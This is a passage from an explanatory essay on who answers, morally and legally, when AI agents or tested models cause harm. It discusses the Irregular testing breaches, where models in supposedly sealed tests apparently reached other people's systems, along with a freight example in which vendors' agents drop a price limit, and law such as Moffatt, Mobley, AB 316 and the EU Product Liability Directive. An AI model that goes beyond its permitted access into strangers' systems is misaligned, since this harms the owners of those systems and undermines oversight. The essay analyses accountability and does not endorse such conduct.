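**Knowledge** differs before and after late July. Before then, none of the companies seems to have known about the breaches, so the question is what each should have expected. A supposedly sealed test that isn't sealed is the sort of mistake Thompson thinks a competent person should anticipate. Irregular also knew that an invented name might belong to someone, because it normally checks for this. Calling the mistake a "misconfiguration" resembles the talk of "bugs" that Nissenbaum criticizes, because it makes a setting that somebody chose or overlooked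 sound like a property of computers. After late July, all four AI companies knew, so any further silence was a choice.

The **duty to answer** doesn't depend on settling the other three. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* separates answering for harm from the narrower legal question of who must pay for it. After the 2010 Deepwater Horizon oil spill, which Thompson discusses, the US government held BP responsible for managing the clean-up and compensating victims while inquiries were still dividing the fault among BP and other companies. An AI company whose model has entered someone else's systems could likewise explain itself to the owner before arguing with its testing firm over who was at fault.

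### Shared responsibility or one party's duty

The case for shared responsibility rests on how the mistakes combined. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) observes that a risk may come from the way several companies' technologies interact rather than from any one company's decision. The paper would divide responsibility according to each party's contribution, knowledge, control and capacity to prevent harm.

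That fits the facts quite well. Telling a model that it has no internet access does no harm in a sealed test. Irregular points out that an internet connection can be useful in a test because real attackers use the internet. An invented name is harmless if the model can't reach its real owner. The danger came from combining all three when the two sides had not made sure that they meant the same setup. Irregular now plans to document each test's assumptions with its customers, which implies that both sides contributed to the misunderstanding. It also says that it typically turns around thousands of simulations in 48 to 72 hours, which leaves customers little time to inspect anything.

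The opposing case is that Irregular's duty was much clearer than anyone else's. Keeping the test away from strangers was a central part of its job, and a simple check of the connection would probably have revealed the problem. Irregular believes that better use of existing safeguards could prevent most incidents of this kind. A company that expects to take a fifth of the blame also has less reason to check than one that expects to take all of it.

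The second case is stronger on prevention, at least for the connection and the name, but it doesn't clear the AI companies. They chose the supplier and knew that their models were capable enough to need testing. If blaming Irregular were a complete defense, an AI company could escape its duty to strangers by hiring someone else to run its tests. The EU's financial rules don't allow banks this defense.

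Braham and van Hees's distinction between responsibility voids and fragmented responsibility is useful for this middle position. In a responsibility void, people's actions combine to produce a result for which none of them is responsible. In fragmented responsibility, different people are responsible for different features of the result. The Irregular incidents look fragmented, since somebody could have fixed the problem in each row of the table above. The case of the truck that misses its ferry because of a queue at the port is much closer to a void.

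Responsibility was therefore shared in the sense that different companies must answer for different mistakes, but someone in particular still had to check the connection.

This judgment relies on the companies' own accounts. As of early October 2026, no regulator or independent investigator seems to have published findings on Irregular's tests, and Irregular said its own audit was still under way. If evidence showed, for example, that a customer had asked for internet access or known about it, much of the fault would shift from Irregular to that customer.

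### Choosing who answers beforehand

Thompson's solution is to assign responsibility before the next failure. Investigators first separate individual mistakes from faults in how an organization works. Then they give named people the precise task of watching for those faults. This involves more people, but everyone knows whom to ask if the faults return.

He insists that the overseers be independent. One of his examples is the financial crisis that began in 2007. Banks paid the agencies that rated the securities the banks were selling, so an agency that gave poor ratings risked losing the client. A US Senate proposal would have had an independent board choose the agency for each new security, but Congress dropped it from the final law.

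Irregular has a related conflict of interest, because the companies whose models it tests are its customers. Its promised changes include more manual review, repeated checks of invented names, an internal team to challenge its assumptions, and an agreed way to share evidence such as transcripts. These are sensible, but they leave Irregular and its customers checking one another. An outside body could confirm that a test is sealed before it starts, and receive reports of any breach without waiting for the customers to be ready.

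Cobbe and colleagues give another reason to make such arrangements early. A company that can't see past its horizon may not know whom it must answer to, and so which records to keep. In the freight order, C has no reason to save anything for a customer it has never heard of.

The three vendors could fix this in their contracts without agreeing on who pays for a failure. C would have to tell B within a day of learning that a shipment had broken one of its conditions, B would have to tell A, and A would have to tell the user. Each would also keep its messages for a set period. The user would then learn that the shipment had gone by air even if B and C were still arguing over which of them had lost the "not by air" condition.

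## Legal liability when agents from several vendors fail

Vendors that have agreed to report failures may still disagree about who pays, and then the user has to rely on the law. In one version of the freight order, two vendors make mistakes. Agent A sends B the user's whole order, including her 5,000-euro limit. B asks C for "the fastest route to Oslo" and leaves out the price limit and the ban on air freight. C books a cargo flight for 9,000 euros but files the customs papers late, so the part arrives on Monday.

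A signed payment mandate could have blocked the charge, but the user had not signed one. Vendor A bills her 9,000 euros, 4,000 above her limit, and an idle machine costs her another 2,000. When she asks for the 6,000 euros back, vendor A truthfully says that B ignored the order. Vendor B says, also truthfully, that C chose the flight and missed the deadline. Vendor C says that nobody told it about a price limit, which is true as well.

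### The company that faces the user

A contract normally binds only the parties who made it. The user's only agreement is with vendor A, so her claim starts there. A well-known decision on a company's liability for its automated assistant is *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), from British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which hears small claims.

Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother had just died, asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about bereavement fares. The chatbot said customers could claim the reduction up to 90 days after the airline issued the ticket, even if they had already traveled, but it linked to a page that ruled out claims after travel. Moffatt paid 1,630.36 Canadian dollars for two flights. Air Canada refused a partial refund, although an employee admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words".

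Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal took this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called it "a remarkable submission". It held that the airline was responsible for everything on its website, including the chatbot, and that customers did not have to check one part of the site against another. Air Canada had to pay $812.02, including $650.88 in damages.

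On this reasoning, vendor A could not avoid liability by saying that its assistant had acted alone. But the claim was for negligent misrepresentation, so Moffatt had to show that the airline failed to take reasonable care. Vendor A could reply that it chose a reputable freight vendor and passed on every condition. That defense is fairly strong for the late arrival but weak for the price, because agent A only had to compare 9,000 with 5,000 before paying.

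The tribunal also rejected the airline's contract defense because the airline did not produce the terms it relied on. The airline gave no figure for the reduced fare either, so the tribunal accepted the 380 dollars per flight that Moffatt had heard by telephone. Vendor A would be in the same position if it blamed B without producing the message it had sent to B.

Business Law Today points out that *Moffatt* is not a court decision. A judge elsewhere may find it persuasive but does not have to follow it.

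### The software vendor behind the business

In *Mobley v. Workday*, a lawsuit that began in 2023, job applicants are trying to hold a software supplier liable instead of the employers they applied to. Workday sells software that employers use to manage staff and screen applications. The applicants allege that its screening tools discriminate by race, sex, age and disability.

In July 2024, federal judge Rita Lin in Northern California let job applicants' case against Workday continue on the theory that Workday was the employers' agent. In law, an agent is a person or company that acts on another's behalf, whether or not it uses AI. US laws against job discrimination cover an employer's agents, and the applicants allege that employers delegated the task of rejecting candidates to Workday's software.

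Lin dismissed the claims of intentional discrimination (*AI weeds out older and minority job applicants, lawsuit against Workday claims*, The Spokesman-Review). She kept the claims of disparate impact, under which a tool can be unlawful because of its effect on a group even if nobody intended that effect. The case survived another challenge in June 2026 (Sellers, 2026, *Workday AI bias case moves forward, putting HR hiring tools on notice*).

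The current dispute is over whether applicants can sue together. The applicants argue that Workday used the same screening design for all its customers, so a court can decide once for everyone whether the design discriminates, according to Duane Morris lawyers Maatman, Brown and Underwood in *The Class Action Weekly Wire*. On 10 November 2026 Workday opposed this and asked Lin to break up a group of more than 15,000 people who had joined the age claim, according to Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026). Workday called itself "a software vendor that made none of the decisions they challenge" and said that two different companies had built the three disputed features and that each customer chose whether to switch them on. Lin plans to hold a hearing on the class in March, according to Boursorama's *Workday affirme que des millions de candidats à un emploi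 ne peuvent...*.

To belong to the age-discrimination group, an applicant must show that the software "scored, sorted, ranked, or screened" them, and Workday says there is no evidence that it did. Applicants can hardly tell either way. Boursorama reports that experts think lawsuits over such tools are rare partly because many candidates don't know that employers use them. Likewise, the freight user can't sue C, a carrier she has never heard of.

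The court in *Mobley* has ruled that applicants may try to prove Workday is liable, but it has not found Workday liable. The theory depends on discrimination law, so it would not apply directly to a freight bill. Neither *Mobley* nor *Moffatt* was about one AI agent dealing with another, so a court would have to extend their reasoning to cover vendors B and C.

### Blaming the AI

California's AB 316, which the governor signed in October 2025, bars a vendor from arguing that its AI made the decision and that no person at the company could have known. According to the Office of Assemblywoman Maggy Krell's *Governor signs bill that will help ensure accountability for AI harm* (2025), Krell wrote the bill with cases in mind where AI had coaxed children into self-harm, but the law covers harm of any kind.

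Section 1714.46 of the California Civil Code bars a defendant that developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing in its defense that the AI caused the harm autonomously. Vendor C could not excuse the flight by saying that its agent picked it unprompted. Vendor A probably couldn't make that argument about B's agent either, because A arguably "used" that agent when it sent the order.

AB 316 stops vendors from blaming the AI, but it leaves every other defense intact. A vendor may still argue that it did not cause the harm, that nobody could have foreseen it, or that another company was more at fault. For example, C could show that B had left out the price limit.

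It also creates no new right to compensation, so the user would still need an ordinary claim, such as negligence. The California Senate Judiciary Committee summarizes the existing rule that people are responsible for injuries they cause through a lack of ordinary care, except to the extent that the injured person was also careless. The user would also need a vendor she could sue under California law, which is unlikely for a shipment from Turin to Oslo.

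### Software as a product in the European Union

The European Union's Product Liability Directive, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), makes manufacturers liable for damage from defective products even without proof that they were careless. Member states must put it into national law by 9 December 2026. Under a correction published that May, it applies to products placed on the market after 8 December. Rules from 1985 still cover earlier products. An agent launched in 2025 could come under the new rules after a substantial software update, which counts as a new product.

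The Directive treats software as a product, whether a customer installs it or uses it over the internet, so a company that develops an AI system is a manufacturer. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect. In the preamble, the European Union adds that a manufacturer that designs a product capable of developing unexpected behavior remains liable for harm the behavior causes. This rules out much the same excuse as AB 316 does.

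Neither services as such nor information counts as a product, so Vendor B might argue that the harm came from the words in its message, not from its software. A claimant could reply that B's program dropped the condition while it was running, and that the preamble describes software as capable of causing damage "through its execution". Courts will have to decide which argument applies to agents.

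#### When one vendor's agent is part of another's product

A manufacturer also answers for a defective component if it integrated the component itself or agreed to the integration. The component's maker is liable as well. Applied to agents A and B, the rule gives different results depending on how the two came to work together:

- **Vendor A advertises B's freight agent as part of its assistant.** B's agent is a component within vendor A's control, and both vendors answer for its defects.
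- **The user connects B's agent to her assistant herself.** Vendor A only made the connection technically possible, which the preamble does not count as consent. She would have to claim against vendor B.
- **Agent A finds B's card and sends it work.** Nobody at vendor A approved B, but vendor A's software made the connection.

A2A makes it easy for the last case to arise, but the Directive does not settle it. The rule covers connections that the manufacturer "performs" as well as those it authorizes, so a court could reasonably hold vendor A responsible for what its agent did. However, the drafters' examples are products such as smart fridges and televisions, whose makers usually know what they are combining.

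If an injured person can't identify a liable company in the EU, she can ask the product's distributor to name one, or to name its own supplier. The distributor becomes liable if it doesn't do so within a month, so it has a reason to know where the product came from. The same rule applies to an online marketplace if an average consumer would think that the marketplace, or a trader under its control, provides the product. A marketplace for agents would therefore be unwise to list an agent whose card omits the name of the company that provides it.

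### Which losses the Directive covers

The Directive compensates individuals, not companies, and only for certain kinds of damage. Losses connected with the freight order would fall on either side of the line:

| Loss | Covered? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 4,000 euros above the price limit | No | Purely financial |
| 2,000 euros for the idle machine | No | Purely financial |
| An airport loader's burns when a battery in the part overheats | Yes | Personal injury |
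| A cracked part that the user owns and uses only for work | No | Property used exclusively for professional purposes |
| A cracked part that she uses both at home and for work | Yes | Property with mixed use |
| Family photographs that an agent deletes | Yes, unless she can restore them for free | Data not used for professional purposes |
| Her address sold to advertisers | No | Privacy, which data protection law covers |

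If a loss is covered, so are the financial consequences. The loader could claim lost wages as well as medical costs.

The user has to rely on contract to recover her 6,000 euros, or on national negligence rules like the one in *Moffatt*. She claims from vendor A, A claims from B, and B claims from C. Each claim depends on the terms between the two parties. If vendor A's terms limit its liability to a month's subscription, she may get very little unless national law invalidates the limit. Conventions on the international carriage of goods may also cap what C owes for a delay. Under the Directive, by contrast, no contract term can limit the loader's compensation.

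### Getting evidence from an opaque vendor

The loader would know even less than the user about the messages between the agents. The Directive eases his burden of proof in several steps:

1. He presents enough facts to make his claim plausible, such as the shipping papers and the user's original order.
2. At his request, the court orders vendor B to disclose relevant evidence that it holds. The order must be necessary and proportionate, so it could cover B's message to C but not B's whole customer list.
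3. If B fails to disclose the evidence, the court presumes that B's software was defective.
4. Once a defect is established, the court presumes that it caused the burns if such injuries typically follow from that kind of defect.
5. B can try to rebut either presumption.

B would find it hard to justify refusing just to keep its margin private, because the court can protect trade secrets, for example by redacting copies or limiting who can attend hearings. B may even have to compile records into a new document that the loader can understand.

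A court must also presume a defect, a causal link or both if the case remains excessively difficult to prove despite the disclosure, particularly because of its technical complexity, and the claimant shows that the defect or the link is likely. According to the preamble, a claimant does not have to explain the inner workings of an AI system. This would help the loader if he had every message but could not show why B's model dropped a condition.

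Under the Directive, however, a vendor need only disclose evidence "at the defendant's disposal", so one that deleted its logs after two weeks may have nothing to disclose. A court presumes a defect if a product lacks logging that the law requires, but A2A's advice to keep logs is only a recommendation. The Directive also leaves it to national law whether a court can order disclosure from companies outside the lawsuit, so if the loader sued only vendor A, he might not get vendor C's records.

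Some rules reward vendors for keeping records. The maker of a component escapes liability if it proves that the defect came from instructions given by the manufacturer of the whole product. If a court regarded C's agent as a component of B's, C could use B's message to defend itself. The three-year limit for suing starts only when the injured person knows, or should know, which company may be liable, so hiding a subcontractor doesn't use up that time. However, the right to compensation generally ends after 10 years.

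### Written agreements under the AI Act

Article 25 of the EU's AI Act, as amended in July 2026, requires a company that provides a high-risk AI system to have a written agreement with any third party whose model, tools, services or components the system uses. The agreement specifies the information, technical access and other help that the provider needs to comply with the Act (European Commission AI Act Service Desk, *Article 25*).

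The duty will apply from 2 December 2027 to systems that are high-risk because of their use, such as those that assess job or credit applicants, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products. The European Union postponed both dates, partly because technical standards were late.

An agent that books freight is not normally high-risk, so Article 25 wouldn't help the user. In the earlier example of the bank that uses agents to process mortgages, the provider of agent A would need an agreement with vendor B. It is less clear whether the provider would also need one with C, the translator that B hired. C's service is "used" in the high-risk system, but B chose C, possibly seconds before sending it a payslip to translate. CERRE, a Brussels think tank, observes in *Information Sharing and Cooperation along the AI Value Chain* (2026) that AI supply chains are often far more complex and dynamic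 than the roles defined in the Act.

Two exceptions favor vendors that want to stay opaque. The first exempts suppliers that publish tools or components under a free and open-source license from the written-agreement rule, unless they publish general-purpose AI models. The second applies when a company turns an ordinary AI system into a high-risk one, for example by using a general assistant to rank job applicants. That company takes over the provider's duties, and the original provider must give it documentation, disclose known failure modes and allow access for testing, unless the original provider clearly specified beforehand that nobody may put its system to high-risk use.

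Article 25 of the EU AI Act doesn't determine who must pay compensation. *General-Purpose AI under the EU AI Act* (Teichmann, 2026) proposes a way to allocate duties among model providers, fine-tuners, integrators and deployers, using principles such as control, foreseeability and benefit. The framework isn't law, and it covers duties under the Act rather than how to divide a loss.

### Three rules for dividing the loss

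The law is clearest about injuries and damaged property, for which the Directive makes the responsible companies jointly liable. For a purely financial loss like the user's 6,000 euros, the outcome depends on contracts and national law. The three rules below are proposals for such a loss, although each is modelled on existing law or a proposal discussed earlier.

#### The user-facing company pays first

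Vendor A would refund the full 6,000 euros and then recover what it could from B and C. The user would deal only with vendor A, the only company she chose. Vendor A selected B, can negotiate terms with it and can insure against its mistakes. If vendor A has to pay whenever B fails, it will choose freight vendors more carefully. EU banking rules similarly hold the bank responsible, and the liability firebreak proposed by Tomašev and colleagues puts the same burden on an agent in the middle of a chain.

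This rule requires the least disclosure from opaque vendors. To make a claim, the user needs only her original order, her bill and proof of her loss. Vendor A needs B's message to C to recover its money, but it can require access to such messages in its contract with B. If B refuses to sign, vendor A can use another vendor.

The main weakness of holding vendor A liable for its suppliers' failures is that vendor A may be a small company that can't afford the loss. A cautious vendor might also stop delegating to new suppliers, or charge every customer more to cover failures it can't see.

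#### Each vendor pays for its own hop

B would pay the 4,000 euros because it dropped the price limit, and C would pay the 2,000 because it filed the customs papers late. Each company would pay for the mistakes it could have prevented most easily. The vendor of a small translation or booking agent could then join a chain without being liable for every other vendor's mistakes. This rule resembles the comparative fault that AB 316 allows defendants to argue.

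It also needs the most evidence, because the user would have to learn that C exists and obtain the messages between all three vendors. Xiong and colleagues write that A2A's opacity makes it harder to assign liability. Automated methods for finding the agent at fault also make many mistakes, even with complete logs.

Complete records might not settle the argument either. Vendor B could say that agent A saw the 9,000-euro price and paid it, so vendor A should share the 4,000 euros. If nobody made a clear mistake, for example when a queue at the port makes a truck miss its ferry, the user would bear the whole loss.

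#### All the vendors are jointly liable

Under joint and several liability, the user could claim the full 6,000 euros from any of the three vendors, and they would divide it among themselves afterwards. This protects the user if one vendor goes bankrupt and gives each vendor a reason to check on the others. A vendor that has paid for someone else's mistake will also want to produce its records to get the money back. The Directive already applies this rule to companies that are liable for the same injury or property damage.

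The user would need to prove only her loss and which companies took part. She could get vendor B's name from vendor A, but she might have to get vendor C's name from B. The vendors would still need one another's messages to work out how much each should pay.

The cost to small vendors is the strongest objection. C could have to pay 6,000 euros when its own mistake cost 2,000, and then pursue B in another country for the rest. The Directive's one concession to small software makers is that a manufacturer using their software can agree not to seek repayment from them. Such an agreement does not reduce what they owe an injured person.

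#### How the rules perform when something is missing

The differences matter most when a vendor hides its records or runs out of money:

| Rule | All records are available | B withholds its records | Vendor A is bankrupt |
|---|---|---|---|
| User-facing company pays first | 6,000 euros from A | 6,000 euros from A, which may not recover it | Little or nothing |
| Each vendor pays for its own hop | 4,000 euros from B and 2,000 from C | 2,000 euros from C, if the shipping papers prove its delay | 4,000 euros from B and 2,000 from C |
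| Joint liability | 6,000 euros from any vendor | 6,000 euros from A or B | 6,000 euros from B, or from C if she can name it |

In the middle column, the per-hop rule leaves 4,000 euros unpaid. Vendor A can prove that it sent B the price limit, and the shipping papers prove that C charged 9,000 euros. Without B's message to C, nobody outside those two companies can tell whether B left out the limit or C ignored it.

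A presumption like the one in the Directive would solve much of this problem. If vendor B refused to produce its message, a court or arbitrator would assume that B had dropped the limit. Vendor A could put such a clause in its contract with B without waiting for new legislation. The clause would work best alongside the rule that vendor A pays first, because the user would get her money while the vendors argued over the records.

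That combination suits a loss of 6,000 euros, which most companies could pay. The case for joint liability is stronger for a ruined component worth 80,000 euros, because the user's refund would no longer depend on whether her assistant's vendor could afford it.
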